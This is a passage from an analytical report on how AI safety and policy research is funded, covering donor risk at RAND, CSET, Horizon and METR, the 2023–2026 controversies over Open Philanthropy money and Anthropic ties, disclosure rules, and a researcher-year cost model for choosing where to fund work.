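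Defense research centers can depend on AI wealth too. CAST also relies on donors, and a future gift to RAND from an Anthropic millionaire would carry the same risk. RAND's contracts with the Pentagon and other agencies would probably hold up better than such gifts in a technology crash.

### Which payer is likelier to leave

The three cases with the best-documented timing differ in almost every respect.

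| | Pentagon and IDA, 2025 | FTX and its grantees, 2022 | Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Reorganization of one office | Bankruptcy after fraud | Fall in the value of assets |
| Warning | Six days | Almost none | Several months |
| Money already paid | Safe | Partly reclaimed | Safe |
| Recipient's other income | Contracts with other agencies | Sometimes very little | Many other donors |
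| Outcome | A smaller IDA | Emergency appeals to other funders, and some projects lost | $150 million less than planned |

A private donor is more likely to abandon an independent group than the Pentagon is to abandon RAND, which has worked for the Air Force for more than 75 years. But the Pentagon is more likely than a donor to end some of the work in any given year, and it may give less notice than an honest donor would. A foundation that has signed a three-year grant rarely stops paying halfway through, so a group can usually see the end coming and look for other funding. The collapse of FTX shows the risk of relying on donors whose wealth is new and hard to check.

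The number of payers matters more than their type. If every payer has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any year, a group with one donor has a 41% chance of losing it within five years. An institution with four equal payers that act independently has an 88% chance of losing at least one in that time, but only about a 3% chance of losing all four, so it will suffer cuts regularly but almost never close. RAND's odds lie between these cases, because three of its four FFRDCs answer to the same defense secretary, who could withdraw support from all three at once.

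RAND is more durable than its AI program. If Coefficient Giving and CAST's other donors stopped funding it, most of CAST's research would probably stop. But RAND could move the researchers to sponsors' projects, then return them to AI work within months if it found a new donor. When an independent group closes, its staff have to find other jobs. Good technical people in AI safety can do that quickly, but many of the offers will come from the AI companies.

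## What happens when funding ties become public

A funder can also damage an institution while still supporting it. Open Philanthropy was increasing its support for RAND in autumn 2023 when reporters began to treat that support as a reason to doubt RAND's advice. Members of Congress took up the criticism, and conservative outlets were still adding to it in 2026.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

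On October 13, 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for AI developers. Bordelon described RAND and CSET as part of the same network. Four days later, Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence, a stronger word than any in Politico's opening paragraphs.

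Bordelon's next major story, in mid-December, was about RAND's help with President Biden's executive order on AI. He told Schreckinger that he had also obtained a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Some of the first objections to the gifts came from RAND employees who worried that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members think an AI catastrophe is among the most urgent problems.

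On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, lists three Democrats and three Republicans as the signers, including the committee's chairman and senior Democrat. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a copy of a Politico report, NIST had told committee staff on November 2 that it planned AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition. Its officials then did not mention the plan at a public session or a later briefing.

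The lawmakers complained about this and about the quality of AI safety research. Their letter didn't identify the two groups, but two unnamed people told Politico that RAND was one of them. In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity, presumably the interim study of October 2023, as worrying work that had not gone through academic peer review. *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a reworded copy of the updated article, reports that a RAND spokeswoman, Erin Dick, later objected that the committee had misrepresented RAND. Politico and its sources made the connection to Open Philanthropy's money, which was not part of the letter's main complaint.

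Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation into staff on loan to the government. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation, according to the committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The White House had reported finishing more than 100 tasks under Biden's order after hiring only 150 people for AI work, and Cruz suspected that borrowed employees had done the rest of the work. His July 1, 2024 letter to the science foundation cited a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

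Cruz gave the foundation two weeks to list everyone on loan, with each person's title, office, duties and written agreement, and to count the employees it had assigned to AI work. The foundation had requested money for 1,630 loaned positions, and Cruz complained that its budget did not identify their home institutions. But the foundation has long borrowed university scientists to help run its grant programs, and most of them have nothing to do with AI donors. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) reported the letters on July 9.

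His letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, followed on September 13. Cruz accused RAND of an "outsized role" in writing the order, of close ties to the companies that would benefit from it, and of helping the administration to censor social media. He asked RAND to:

- explain its role in the order;
- identify everyone at RAND who had advised on it, everyone it had hired from the federal government since October 30, 2023, and everyone who had taken pay from another organization since January 2021;
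- list its federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation.

Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) counts five requests, including one about meetings. RAND had until September 27.

The censorship charge concerned research that the Department of Homeland Security bought from RAND in 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy had no connection with that research, but the argument over its gifts gave Cruz an occasion to attack the work.

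Independent groups were targets too. FedScoop reported that in November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, had registered as a foreign agent. American law requires some foreign organizations to register and disclose their activities if they try to influence US politics. Moskovitz was not the only donor under suspicion. Senator Chuck Grassley asked the White House science office for records about fellows paid by the Federation of American Scientists, which had ties to Eric Schmidt.

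In 2025 critics focused on Matheny. Conservative coverage presented him as an effective altruist who had taken the movement's aims into the White House and then to RAND. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny had played no part in writing the order, which is consistent with RAND's earlier statement that its staff had made recommendations. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner began another line of criticism, based on documents about Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought from CSET to the White House.

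### Four charges and what each side accepts

The critics often ran separate charges together, though the evidence for each is different.

| Charge | What both sides accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Donors hid their funding | Open Philanthropy paid for Horizon's first fellows and gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 | Whether anyone meant to conceal it |
| Donors wrote policy | RAND staff advised on the order, and Horizon fellows worked on AI in Congress | Whether the money changed the advice |
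| Donors had a conflict of interest | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 | Whether he or the people he funded would gain |
| Donors diverted attention from present harms | Open Philanthropy gave priority to catastrophic risks | Whether lawmakers neglected other problems as a result |

The charge of hidden funding is only partly right. Open Philanthropy publicly disclosed its gifts to RAND and its grant of nearly $3 million for Horizon's fellows, and said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. But an official who met a fellow would have had to go looking for this information. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, would not tell Politico how much the organization had spent on the fellows since the first grant. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

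Levine and Zwetsloot both denied that their organizations screened fellows for their beliefs about AI risk. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks but said it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview. That wording would have attracted like-minded applicants even without a screening rule. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, thought using Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the tie and called for full disclosure.

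On the second charge, RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that the 2023 gifts had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. CSET's spokeswoman, Tessa Baker, said the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. Bordelon, the reporter who did most to publicize the ties, told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond naming an area to work on. By his account, the donor influenced the subject of research more than its conclusions. The first gift also came too late to explain Jeff Alstott's licensing plan.

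Horizon's case is different because its fellows worked inside government. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that a fellow should not work on issues in which the funder has a policy interest. Horizon replied that it pursues no particular policy goals and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices, and Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator makes the decisions. Stretton's rule would be simple to apply, but would also stop a health foundation from paying for a fellow who works on health. Levine and Zwetsloot pointed to other groups that pay for congressional technology fellows, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later repeated Stretton's charge and Horizon's answer in almost the same words and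 added little new evidence.

### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and Matheny's trust seat

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. By October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who had recommended the first AI gift to RAND, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy had also granted OpenAI $30 million, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had led an investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

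Levine replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that the OpenAI money was a grant, not an investment. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. This addresses the suspicion that he wanted to get richer, but he could still hope for large profits to give away.

Anthropic announced on September 19, 2023, the day Alstott testified to the Senate, that Matheny had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body of outsiders that can choose some of the company's directors. Hiday said RAND had reviewed the seat for conflicts of interest and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Trustees own no Anthropic shares, but they have a responsibility toward the company, and RAND staff were advising the White House on rules that would apply to it. According to Anthropic, Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible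 conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz still called him a trustee in a September 2024 letter. Matheny had left by then, but he was a trustee when Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023.

Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which is wrong, because its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

Whether RAND's advice favored Anthropic would depend on how a law was written. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licenses would protect the leading companies because few others could meet the requirements. Levine countered that rules limited to the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Both effects are plausible. Alstott also chose a policy that one of Anthropic's founders disliked. Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked to him like "picking winners".

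The charge about diverted attention came mainly from researchers who study bias, privacy and misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University said Congress has so little patience for technology that advocates may get only one chance. Hiday answered that analysts could discuss catastrophic and other risks at the same time, and Baker noted that some CSET researchers concentrate on present harms. Biden's order also covered privacy, discrimination and workers, which weakens the claim that concern about extinction had displaced every other issue.

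Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. However, a committee has to divide a limited number of hearings between the two, whereas a member of the public can worry about both. Bordelon also reported that policy researchers were reluctant to publicly criticize the focus on catastrophe because so much money came from Open Philanthropy, an effect that a survey of the public would not detect.

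### Ben Buchanan's loan to the White House

Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to borrow Buchanan, the director of CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, from Georgetown. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university monthly. Buchanan helped design the limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

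Critics point to two of Moskovitz's financial ties. He was the main source of the $97 million Open Philanthropy gave CSET between 2019 and 2021, and he was an Anthropic investor when a CSET researcher went to work on a policy the company later supported. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

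This is a weaker case than the one against Horizon because the reimbursement meant that taxpayers, rather than donors, paid for Buchanan's time in government. The policy is also hard to trace to Anthropic, which in 2021 was a new company that had not yet sold a product. Many officials in both parties wanted to restrict China's access to chips, and the first Trump administration had already begun to do so. The Examiner conceded that Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean the center's donors were dictating his views.

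The conflict-of-interest rules for borrowed staff would probably not have caught the problem that critics see, because those rules concern the finances of the home organization, here Georgetown. Moskovitz's shares were two steps away, because he funded CSET's funder. A stricter rule could require borrowed staff to disclose any donor who supplies, say, more than half of their unit's budget, a threshold CSET would have met, along with that donor's main investments.

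The Examiner also reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule restricting chip exports. The rule it rescinded in 2025 was a later one that Biden's officials had issued that January to control AI chip sales worldwide. The 2022 limits on sales to China did not depend on it.

### What the publicity cost

RAND lost little that outsiders can measure. Open Philanthropy made five of its seven AI gifts, worth $26 million, after the December 2023 story. RAND's federal work held steady, Matheny kept his job, and Hegseth's 2026 fellowship cuts spared the institution. No public evidence links the autumn 2025 layoffs to the articles, which had appeared long before.

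RAND's most likely loss was the chance to get the NIST grant quickly and without competition. After the House letter, a NIST spokesperson said the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. RAND may have received money later. It also had to answer letters and calm its staff. Nobody has published a count of its invitations to testify or brief before and after the stories, so it is unclear whether RAND also lost access.

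Cruz's letter had little force in September 2024 because, as a senior member of the minority, he could ask for documents but couldn't issue subpoenas on his own. He became the committee's chairman in January 2025 but does not seem to have pursued RAND publicly since.

Horizon has kept growing under Trump, and CSET still has its place at Georgetown.

The donor's reputation may have suffered more than RAND's. Critics of the AI grants went on to attack the rest of Open Philanthropy's record. In 2026 Fox News attacked Coefficient Giving for about $130 million in past criminal justice grants, some of it to groups that wanted to cut police budgets or abolish cash bail. A Coefficient Giving spokesperson said the funding ended in 2021 and had also supported conservatives. The American Conservative Union, for instance, received $612,000. Moskovitz had pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump in 2016,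 which gives Trump's supporters a reason to distrust Moskovitz's grantees regardless of what they write. A recipient can't predict a donor's future politics, and RAND's sponsors now answer to the president Moskovitz campaigned against.

The publicity led Moskovitz to move his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. The Examiner reports that he did so to avoid the appearance of a conflict. But a charitable budget now depends on Anthropic's value, which strengthens some critics' argument.

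Biden's order and the licensing plan both failed, but their opponents had arguments besides the funding stories. A Politico article that Cruz cites described conservatives preparing to attack the order in January 2024, eight months before his letter to RAND. They objected mainly to its burden on companies and its use of emergency powers.

One of RAND's ideas, Alstott's proposal for independent assessment of powerful models, returned under a president who had no reason to favor RAND. In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and gives nobody the power to hold back a model, so it is much weaker than what he proposed.

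These outcomes suggest that a large host can survive a scandal that might close a small group. But RAND's funding ties were news largely because officials expected RAND to be neutral. Few people would be surprised that a donor worried about AI funds an AI safety group.

### METR and Anthropic's shareholders

The charge is harder for an independent group to answer when its donors own shares in the company it has to judge. When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he proposed METR. In an X post two days later, Bass (2026), who writes a Substack newsletter, called for a congressional investigation. He argued that Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, that Good Ventures funds the organizations behind METR, and that METR therefore can't risk hurting Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety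 watchdog conflicted* reported that the post had nearly 5 million views and noted that Protos had not verified the claims. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, was another critic, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

Bass's numbers don't support his conclusion that Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' assets. His $7.7 billion is 0.8% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May, but Forbes gave 0.8% as the upper limit of the donated stake. Good Ventures' latest tax filing reports $10.1 billion of assets and doesn't list Anthropic by name. If the foundation owned $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares on top of that, they would be about 43% of the total. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's November listing, the upper limit would be $12 billion, or slightly more than half. The claim may have become true since Bass made it, but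 outsiders don't know the size of the stake. Moskovitz said the shares are entirely in "our foundation", and Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving wrote that they did not go to Coefficient Giving.

The link to METR is the weakest. METR lists its main donors on its website. They include the Audacious Project, people from the trading firm Jane Street, the Sijbrandij and Packard foundations, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have also directed money to METR, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Bass was wrong to place it "on Anthropic's payroll", because it has never taken money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones.

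METR uses large amounts of free computing from AI companies, provided as tokens, the units in which they sell access to their models. Infobae reports that METR raised $71 million in six months. Protos doubled this to get $142 million a year, but commitments made in six months may cover several years of spending.

A similar chain runs through other investors. Jaan Tallinn, who supplies much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy includes Schmidt Sciences, joined it. If they still own shares, some of METR's money comes from people who gain when Anthropic does. METR's rule against employees' donations doesn't appear to cover investors.

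The strength of that incentive depends on the amounts, which METR doesn't publish. As an invented example, suppose a foundation supplies a fifth of an evaluator's budget and holds 40% of its assets in shares of the company under review. If those shares halve in value, the foundation loses 20% of its assets. If it then cuts all its grants in proportion, the evaluator loses 4% of its budget. An evaluator that the company pays directly could lose the whole contract.

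Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will directly pay one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, to embed staff, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. By this measure, METR is more independent than Accenture. Bass's argument would fit Redwood better than METR, because Coefficient Giving is a major funder of Redwood, and Resolution better still, because Coefficient Giving was its only funder at the start. But Resolution was not founded to audit companies, and the best-known investigation Redwood has joined concerned OpenAI.

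Ties can also be professional or personal. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve organizations that had called for companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and found the same people and funders repeatedly. The head of one member, Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI, CSET and Longview. Several of METR's staff came from AI companies. An older METR page, *Holden Karnofsky*, disclosed that Karnofsky, an unpaid adviser, was married to Anthropic's president. He has since gone to work at Anthropic.

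METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has explained why some of this is hard to avoid. METR has to assess complicated arguments about how companies train their models, so it needs people those companies would otherwise hire. A group staffed only by people from outside the industry would be easier to trust, but companies could mislead it more easily.

On October 15, 2026, a month after Bass's post, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design. These terms are better than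 those METR accepted for its 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.

METR's first major report on Anthropic after the controversy, published on November 5, came from an earlier, separate review. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This was awkward for Anthropic's chief executive, who had just called for a slowdown. But the company was about to list its shares, and investors may well have liked hearing that its work was speeding up, so the finding doesn't show whether METR would publish something that hurt the share price. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but admitted that the company had redacted "a lot", which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

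### What disclosure can fix

The institutions follow different rules.

| Institution | What it discloses | How it limits its payers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Organizations that commission $100,000 of work or more, and usually a notice in donor-funded reports | Bars funders from influencing its analysis |
| CSET | Confirmed in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor | Keeps control of its projects and recommendations |
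| Horizon | Did not tell Politico what share of its money came from Open Philanthropy | Doesn't direct fellows to particular offices |
| METR | Main donors, without amounts | Refuses money from AI companies, and reports conflicts it can't remove |

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, gives outsiders more information about its funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and amount. Three Coefficient Giving entries for 2026 total about $26 million, which makes the largest funder easy to identify. Epoch had learned from an earlier failure to disclose funding promptly. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test, but Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch explained that its contract had restricted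 what it could reveal and conceded that it should have negotiated harder.

The law requires less disclosure than this. American private foundations have to publish their grants, but public charities don't have to name their donors publicly, and a gift through a donor-advised fund conceals the original donor. Nongovernment witnesses who testify to House committees must disclose related federal grants and contracts and payments from foreign governments, but not gifts from private donors. A RAND witness would have to report a Pentagon contract on AI but could leave out the Open Philanthropy gift. Agencies also don't have to report loaned staff to the Office of Personnel Management. Publishing the loan agreements and the home institutions' main funders would answer most of what Cruz asked the agencies.

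Prompt disclosure can remove the charge of secrecy, which is often the most damaging part of a story, but it does much less to answer the other three charges. For example, a funding notice on a RAND report shows who paid for it but can't show which studies RAND's staff never proposed.

Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to reveal the incentive, and the people they advised didn't correct enough for the exaggeration. Disclosure can also make readers too skeptical. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave doctors invented summaries of drug trials, and the doctors trusted the industry-funded ones less even when the methods were rigorous. An official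 who sees a donor's name on a RAND report could ignore sound work for the same reason.

Recusal deals with a conflict more directly, as when Matheny left Anthropic's trust. An evaluator could also refuse grants from anyone with a large stake in a company it assesses, though in 2026 this would exclude many of the field's richest supporters. Pooling money from several companies or governments would make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. METR already receives some government money from Britain and the European Union, which have their own hopes for what it will find.

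## Working out which to fund, and ways to combine them

An evaluator that refuses grants from anyone with a large stake in AI companies will have less money to spend. Donors face similar trade-offs when they choose a host and attach terms to a gift, because each choice changes how much research the money buys. The amount of research is easy to estimate roughly, but it leaves out much of what makes research influential.

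### Counting researcher-years

A researcher-year is one researcher working full-time for a year. A gift delivers:

Researcher-years = (yearly budget ÷ yearly cost per researcher) × (years funded − start-up delay)

The cost per researcher includes salary and a share of spending on managers, offices and computers. The table compares two ways to spend $4 million a year for three years. The inputs are round numbers chosen only to show how the formula works.

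| | Defense research center | New independent group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per researcher | $500,000 | $350,000 |
| Researchers the budget supports | 8 | 11.4 |
| Start-up delay | 3 months | 12 months |
| Researcher-years after three years | 22.0 | 22.9 |

The $350,000 is consistent with a cost of $200,000 per employee if four of every seven employees do research.

The center starts nine months earlier, so it has delivered 6 researcher-years by the time the group begins. The group then gains about 3.4 researcher-years on it each year and catches up after 2.75 years. On this count, the center is the better choice for a donor with money for two years, and the group is better for a donor with money for five.

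But not all of that work will be on the questions the donor cares about. Open Philanthropy's October 2023 gift to RAND went partly to a graduate school and a China center, which a donor interested only in AI might not count in full. Suppose 60% of the center's work counts and 95% of the group's. The totals become 13.2 researcher-years for the center and 21.7 for the group, and the group catches up after about 1.6 years.

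The formula treats money for the idle months as lost. But a group that hires nobody in its first year could save most of that year's budget, and the $12 million would eventually buy 34 researcher-years there, compared with 24 at the center. The delay would then affect only when the work is done. The formula suits a donor who wants results by a fixed date, such as before Congress votes on an AI bill, but it undervalues new groups if the donor can wait.

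### What a researcher at RAND costs

RAND publishes its total costs but not its number of researchers, so its cost per researcher has to be estimated. Three rough methods give figures well below $500,000.

The first uses a price RAND quoted to New Hampshire's insurance department, which chose a contractor in 2025 to study the cost of ground ambulances. NHID (2025) compared the bids by dividing each total by the hours offered. RAND's bid averaged $157 an hour, while those of three consulting firms averaged between $271 and $386. RAND's total of $400,000 was the highest of the four, but it offered about 2,500 hours, nearly twice as many as any rival. At 1,800 working hours a year, $157 an hour is about $283,000. That average probably includes junior staff, and an AI specialist would cost more.

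The second uses tax filings. ProPublica's *Rand Corporation* gives RAND's expenses for fiscal 2023 as $413 million, and the filing, also published by ProPublica, lists 2,296 employees. That makes about $180,000 per employee, or $360,000 per researcher if half of them did research, which is a guess. The employee count also includes people who worked for only part of the year. Executives' pay was 0.9% of expenses, so cutting it would hardly lower the price.

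The third uses overhead. In fiscal 2025 RAND spent $323.5 million on pay and benefits for research staff. Its other costs, apart from subcontractors and outside services, came to $160 million, or 49 cents for every dollar of research pay. The ratio was the same in 2024. It includes some direct research costs, such as travel, so it differs from RAND's official overhead rate. At this ratio, a researcher whose pay and benefits cost $250,000 would cost about $374,000 in all. For a researcher to cost $500,000, pay and benefits would have to reach about $335,000, which is plausible for someone an AI company wants to hire but high for a typical policy analyst.

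| Method | Cost per researcher-year |
|---|---|
| Hourly bid, 1,800 hours | $283,000 |
| Expenses per employee, half of them researchers | $360,000 |
| $250,000 of pay and benefits, plus other costs | $374,000 |

There is less evidence on what new groups cost. CSET's first grant was $11 million a year, and by 2021 it had more than 50 staff, so it budgeted roughly $220,000 per person. If four in seven did research, each researcher cost about $385,000. That is close enough to keep the $350,000 estimate. Technical groups such as Resolution can cost far more.

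If the center costs $360,000 per researcher-year and nothing else changes, it produces 30.6 researcher-years over three years and the group produces 22.9. The group then takes about 27 years to catch up instead of 2.75, because the two cost nearly the same per researcher and the group makes up for its late start very slowly. The group's earlier advantage came almost entirely from the assumption that the center costs $500,000 per researcher-year.

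But if only 60% of the center's work counts, the group is ahead again, 21.7 to 18.3, and catches up after 2.2 years. The choice therefore depends on how much of the center's research the donor wanted.

### Which assumptions change the answer

The next table starts from that revised case and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Center | Independent group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| Money lasts 18 months | 8.3 | 5.4 |
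| Money lasts six years | 38.3 | 54.3 |
| The gift to the center is tied to a project, so 95% of the work counts | 29.0 | 21.7 |
| The group already exists and needs only 3 months to hire | 18.3 | 29.9 |
| The group's researchers cost $600,000 each | 18.3 | 12.7 |
| A fifth of the work needs clearances the group can't get | 18.3 | 17.4 |
| The group has a 10% chance of closing at the end of each year | 18.3 | 18.6 |
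| The center would have paid for a quarter of the work anyway | 13.8 | 21.7 |

Tying the gift to a project makes the biggest difference for the defense research center, and choosing an existing group makes the biggest difference for the AI safety option. With both changes, the totals are 29.0 and 29.9, which is effectively a tie given how rough the inputs are.

The row on clearances may overstate the center's advantage, because its staff may not have clearances yet. A donor should count only the questions that require classified information, and the center becomes the better choice once those reach about 16% of the total.

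A donor who pays in installments loses less if a group closes, because the donor can keep the unpaid portion. The 10% is also only an assumption. The center is very unlikely to close altogether, but a new president could end the donor's program, and the table doesn't account for that risk.

Bad publicity about funding hardly changes the number of researcher-years, since RAND's AI program continued after the funding stories. It matters more for how officials treat the results. In the starting case, the group leads by 18% in researcher-years, so the center comes out ahead if officials value a year of its work 20% more than a year of the group's. A funding story could remove that extra value.

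Displacement, the last row, has probably become a bigger problem at RAND since 2023. At the end of September 2025, RAND held $42.2 million of donors' money for general support, up from $18.4 million a year earlier. It held another $18.6 million for the Global and Emerging Risks division, which houses CAST, up from $8.6 million. These sums include unpaid pledges, and the division's money may already be committed to projects, but $18.6 million would pay for about 52 researcher-years at $360,000 each. A new gift for the same work in 2026 would wait behind the money already given or pledged.

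### A program inside a think tank

A donor can get some of the advantages of both kinds of institution by funding a program with a fixed subject inside an established policy group. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that specializes in defense, has run AI work this way for years. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $8,324,325 over three years for CNAS's work on AI policy and governance, according to Good Ventures. That is about $2.8 million a year, which would pay for seven or eight researchers at $360,000 each. The money renewed an existing program, so there was hardly any start-up delay.

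Open Philanthropy had begun with much smaller and more specific grants. It records one of $116,744 for Paul Scharre's work on AI and security. Another paid for outreach by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary who has also been a RAND trustee. Open Philanthropy said he would use it to keep explaining his ideas to American officials and to take them to security leaders abroad. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a third, of $101,187 over 18 months, for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for measures that could stop military uses of AI from starting a conflict by mistake.

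The first large grant, in July 2022, was $4,816,710 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* shows that the amount had risen to $5,149,398 by April 2024. The 2025 grant was 62% larger than that.

The public terms became looser as the sums grew. The small grants specified a person, a task or an end product, while the two large ones specified only a broad subject. A donor learns a lot about a host from a few small grants and may then reasonably trust it with more. But the published record doesn't show whether the $8.3 million came with private agreements on staffing or publication.

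Other funders have made grants to CNAS for specific projects. Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security* describes a grant for unofficial talks in which experts from countries with nuclear weapons were to draft agreements. One would keep decisions to launch nuclear weapons under human control, and another would reduce the risk that autonomous weapons escalate a conflict when they encounter each other. A separate 24-month Carnegie grant, made in September 2018, funded a project on AI and international security. Specific grants make it easy to see whether the recipient did what it promised, but they also commit the recipient to a plan that a change of government in Moscow or Washington could make pointless.

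CNAS would survive if Coefficient Giving left, though its AI program would shrink. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which compiles tax filings, finds $12.2 million of grants to CNAS between 2019 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $3.5 million of that, the most of any foundation, and the Smith Richardson Foundation gave $2.1 million in 13 grants. These totals exclude money from companies and governments, which also fund CNAS. The Good Ventures money came in two payments, in 2023 and 2024, which is consistent with yearly installments of the 2022 grant.

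A program like this does better in the model than either starting option because it begins quickly and a large share of its work is on the donor's subject. The model doesn't count its disadvantages. The host already has a point of view, in this case that of the American defense establishment, and it has other donors whose interests may conflict with the safety donor's.

### Joint projects

RAND and METR's Canary is the best-documented partnership between a defense research center and an independent safety group, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of it. Its September 2025 grant to RAND, $10 million over three years, was for Canary, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which reproduces the funder's description. It covers developing test methods, checking AI systems for dangerous capabilities and sharing the findings. It was the only one of the seven AI gifts tied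 to a project rather than left to Matheny's discretion, and the only one for which the 95% assumption is a better guess than 60%.

A joint project doesn't buy more research. If half of the $4 million a year goes to a center on a tied grant and half to an established group, they deliver 29.4 researcher-years over three years, between the 29.0 and 29.9 that each would deliver with the full amount. Combining them makes sense only if each can do something the other can't, as METR's skill in testing autonomy complements RAND's skill in biology.

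Donors should usually pay each partner directly. If all the money goes to the center and the center passes some on, both may charge overhead on the same dollars. The center also becomes the other partner's customer, which is awkward if they disagree about a result. RAND is used to paying other organizations, though, and spent $53 million on subcontractors and outside services for its research in fiscal 2025.

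The partners need to decide how to handle disagreements before the first test. Suppose METR's tests suggest that a model is dangerous, but RAND's reviewers think the evidence is weak. If both must approve every report, the more cautious partner can block publication. If each may publish alone after giving the other 30 days to comment, the disagreement becomes public, which is uncomfortable but more useful to officials. A confidentiality agreement between one partner and a company could also limit what both partners can say.

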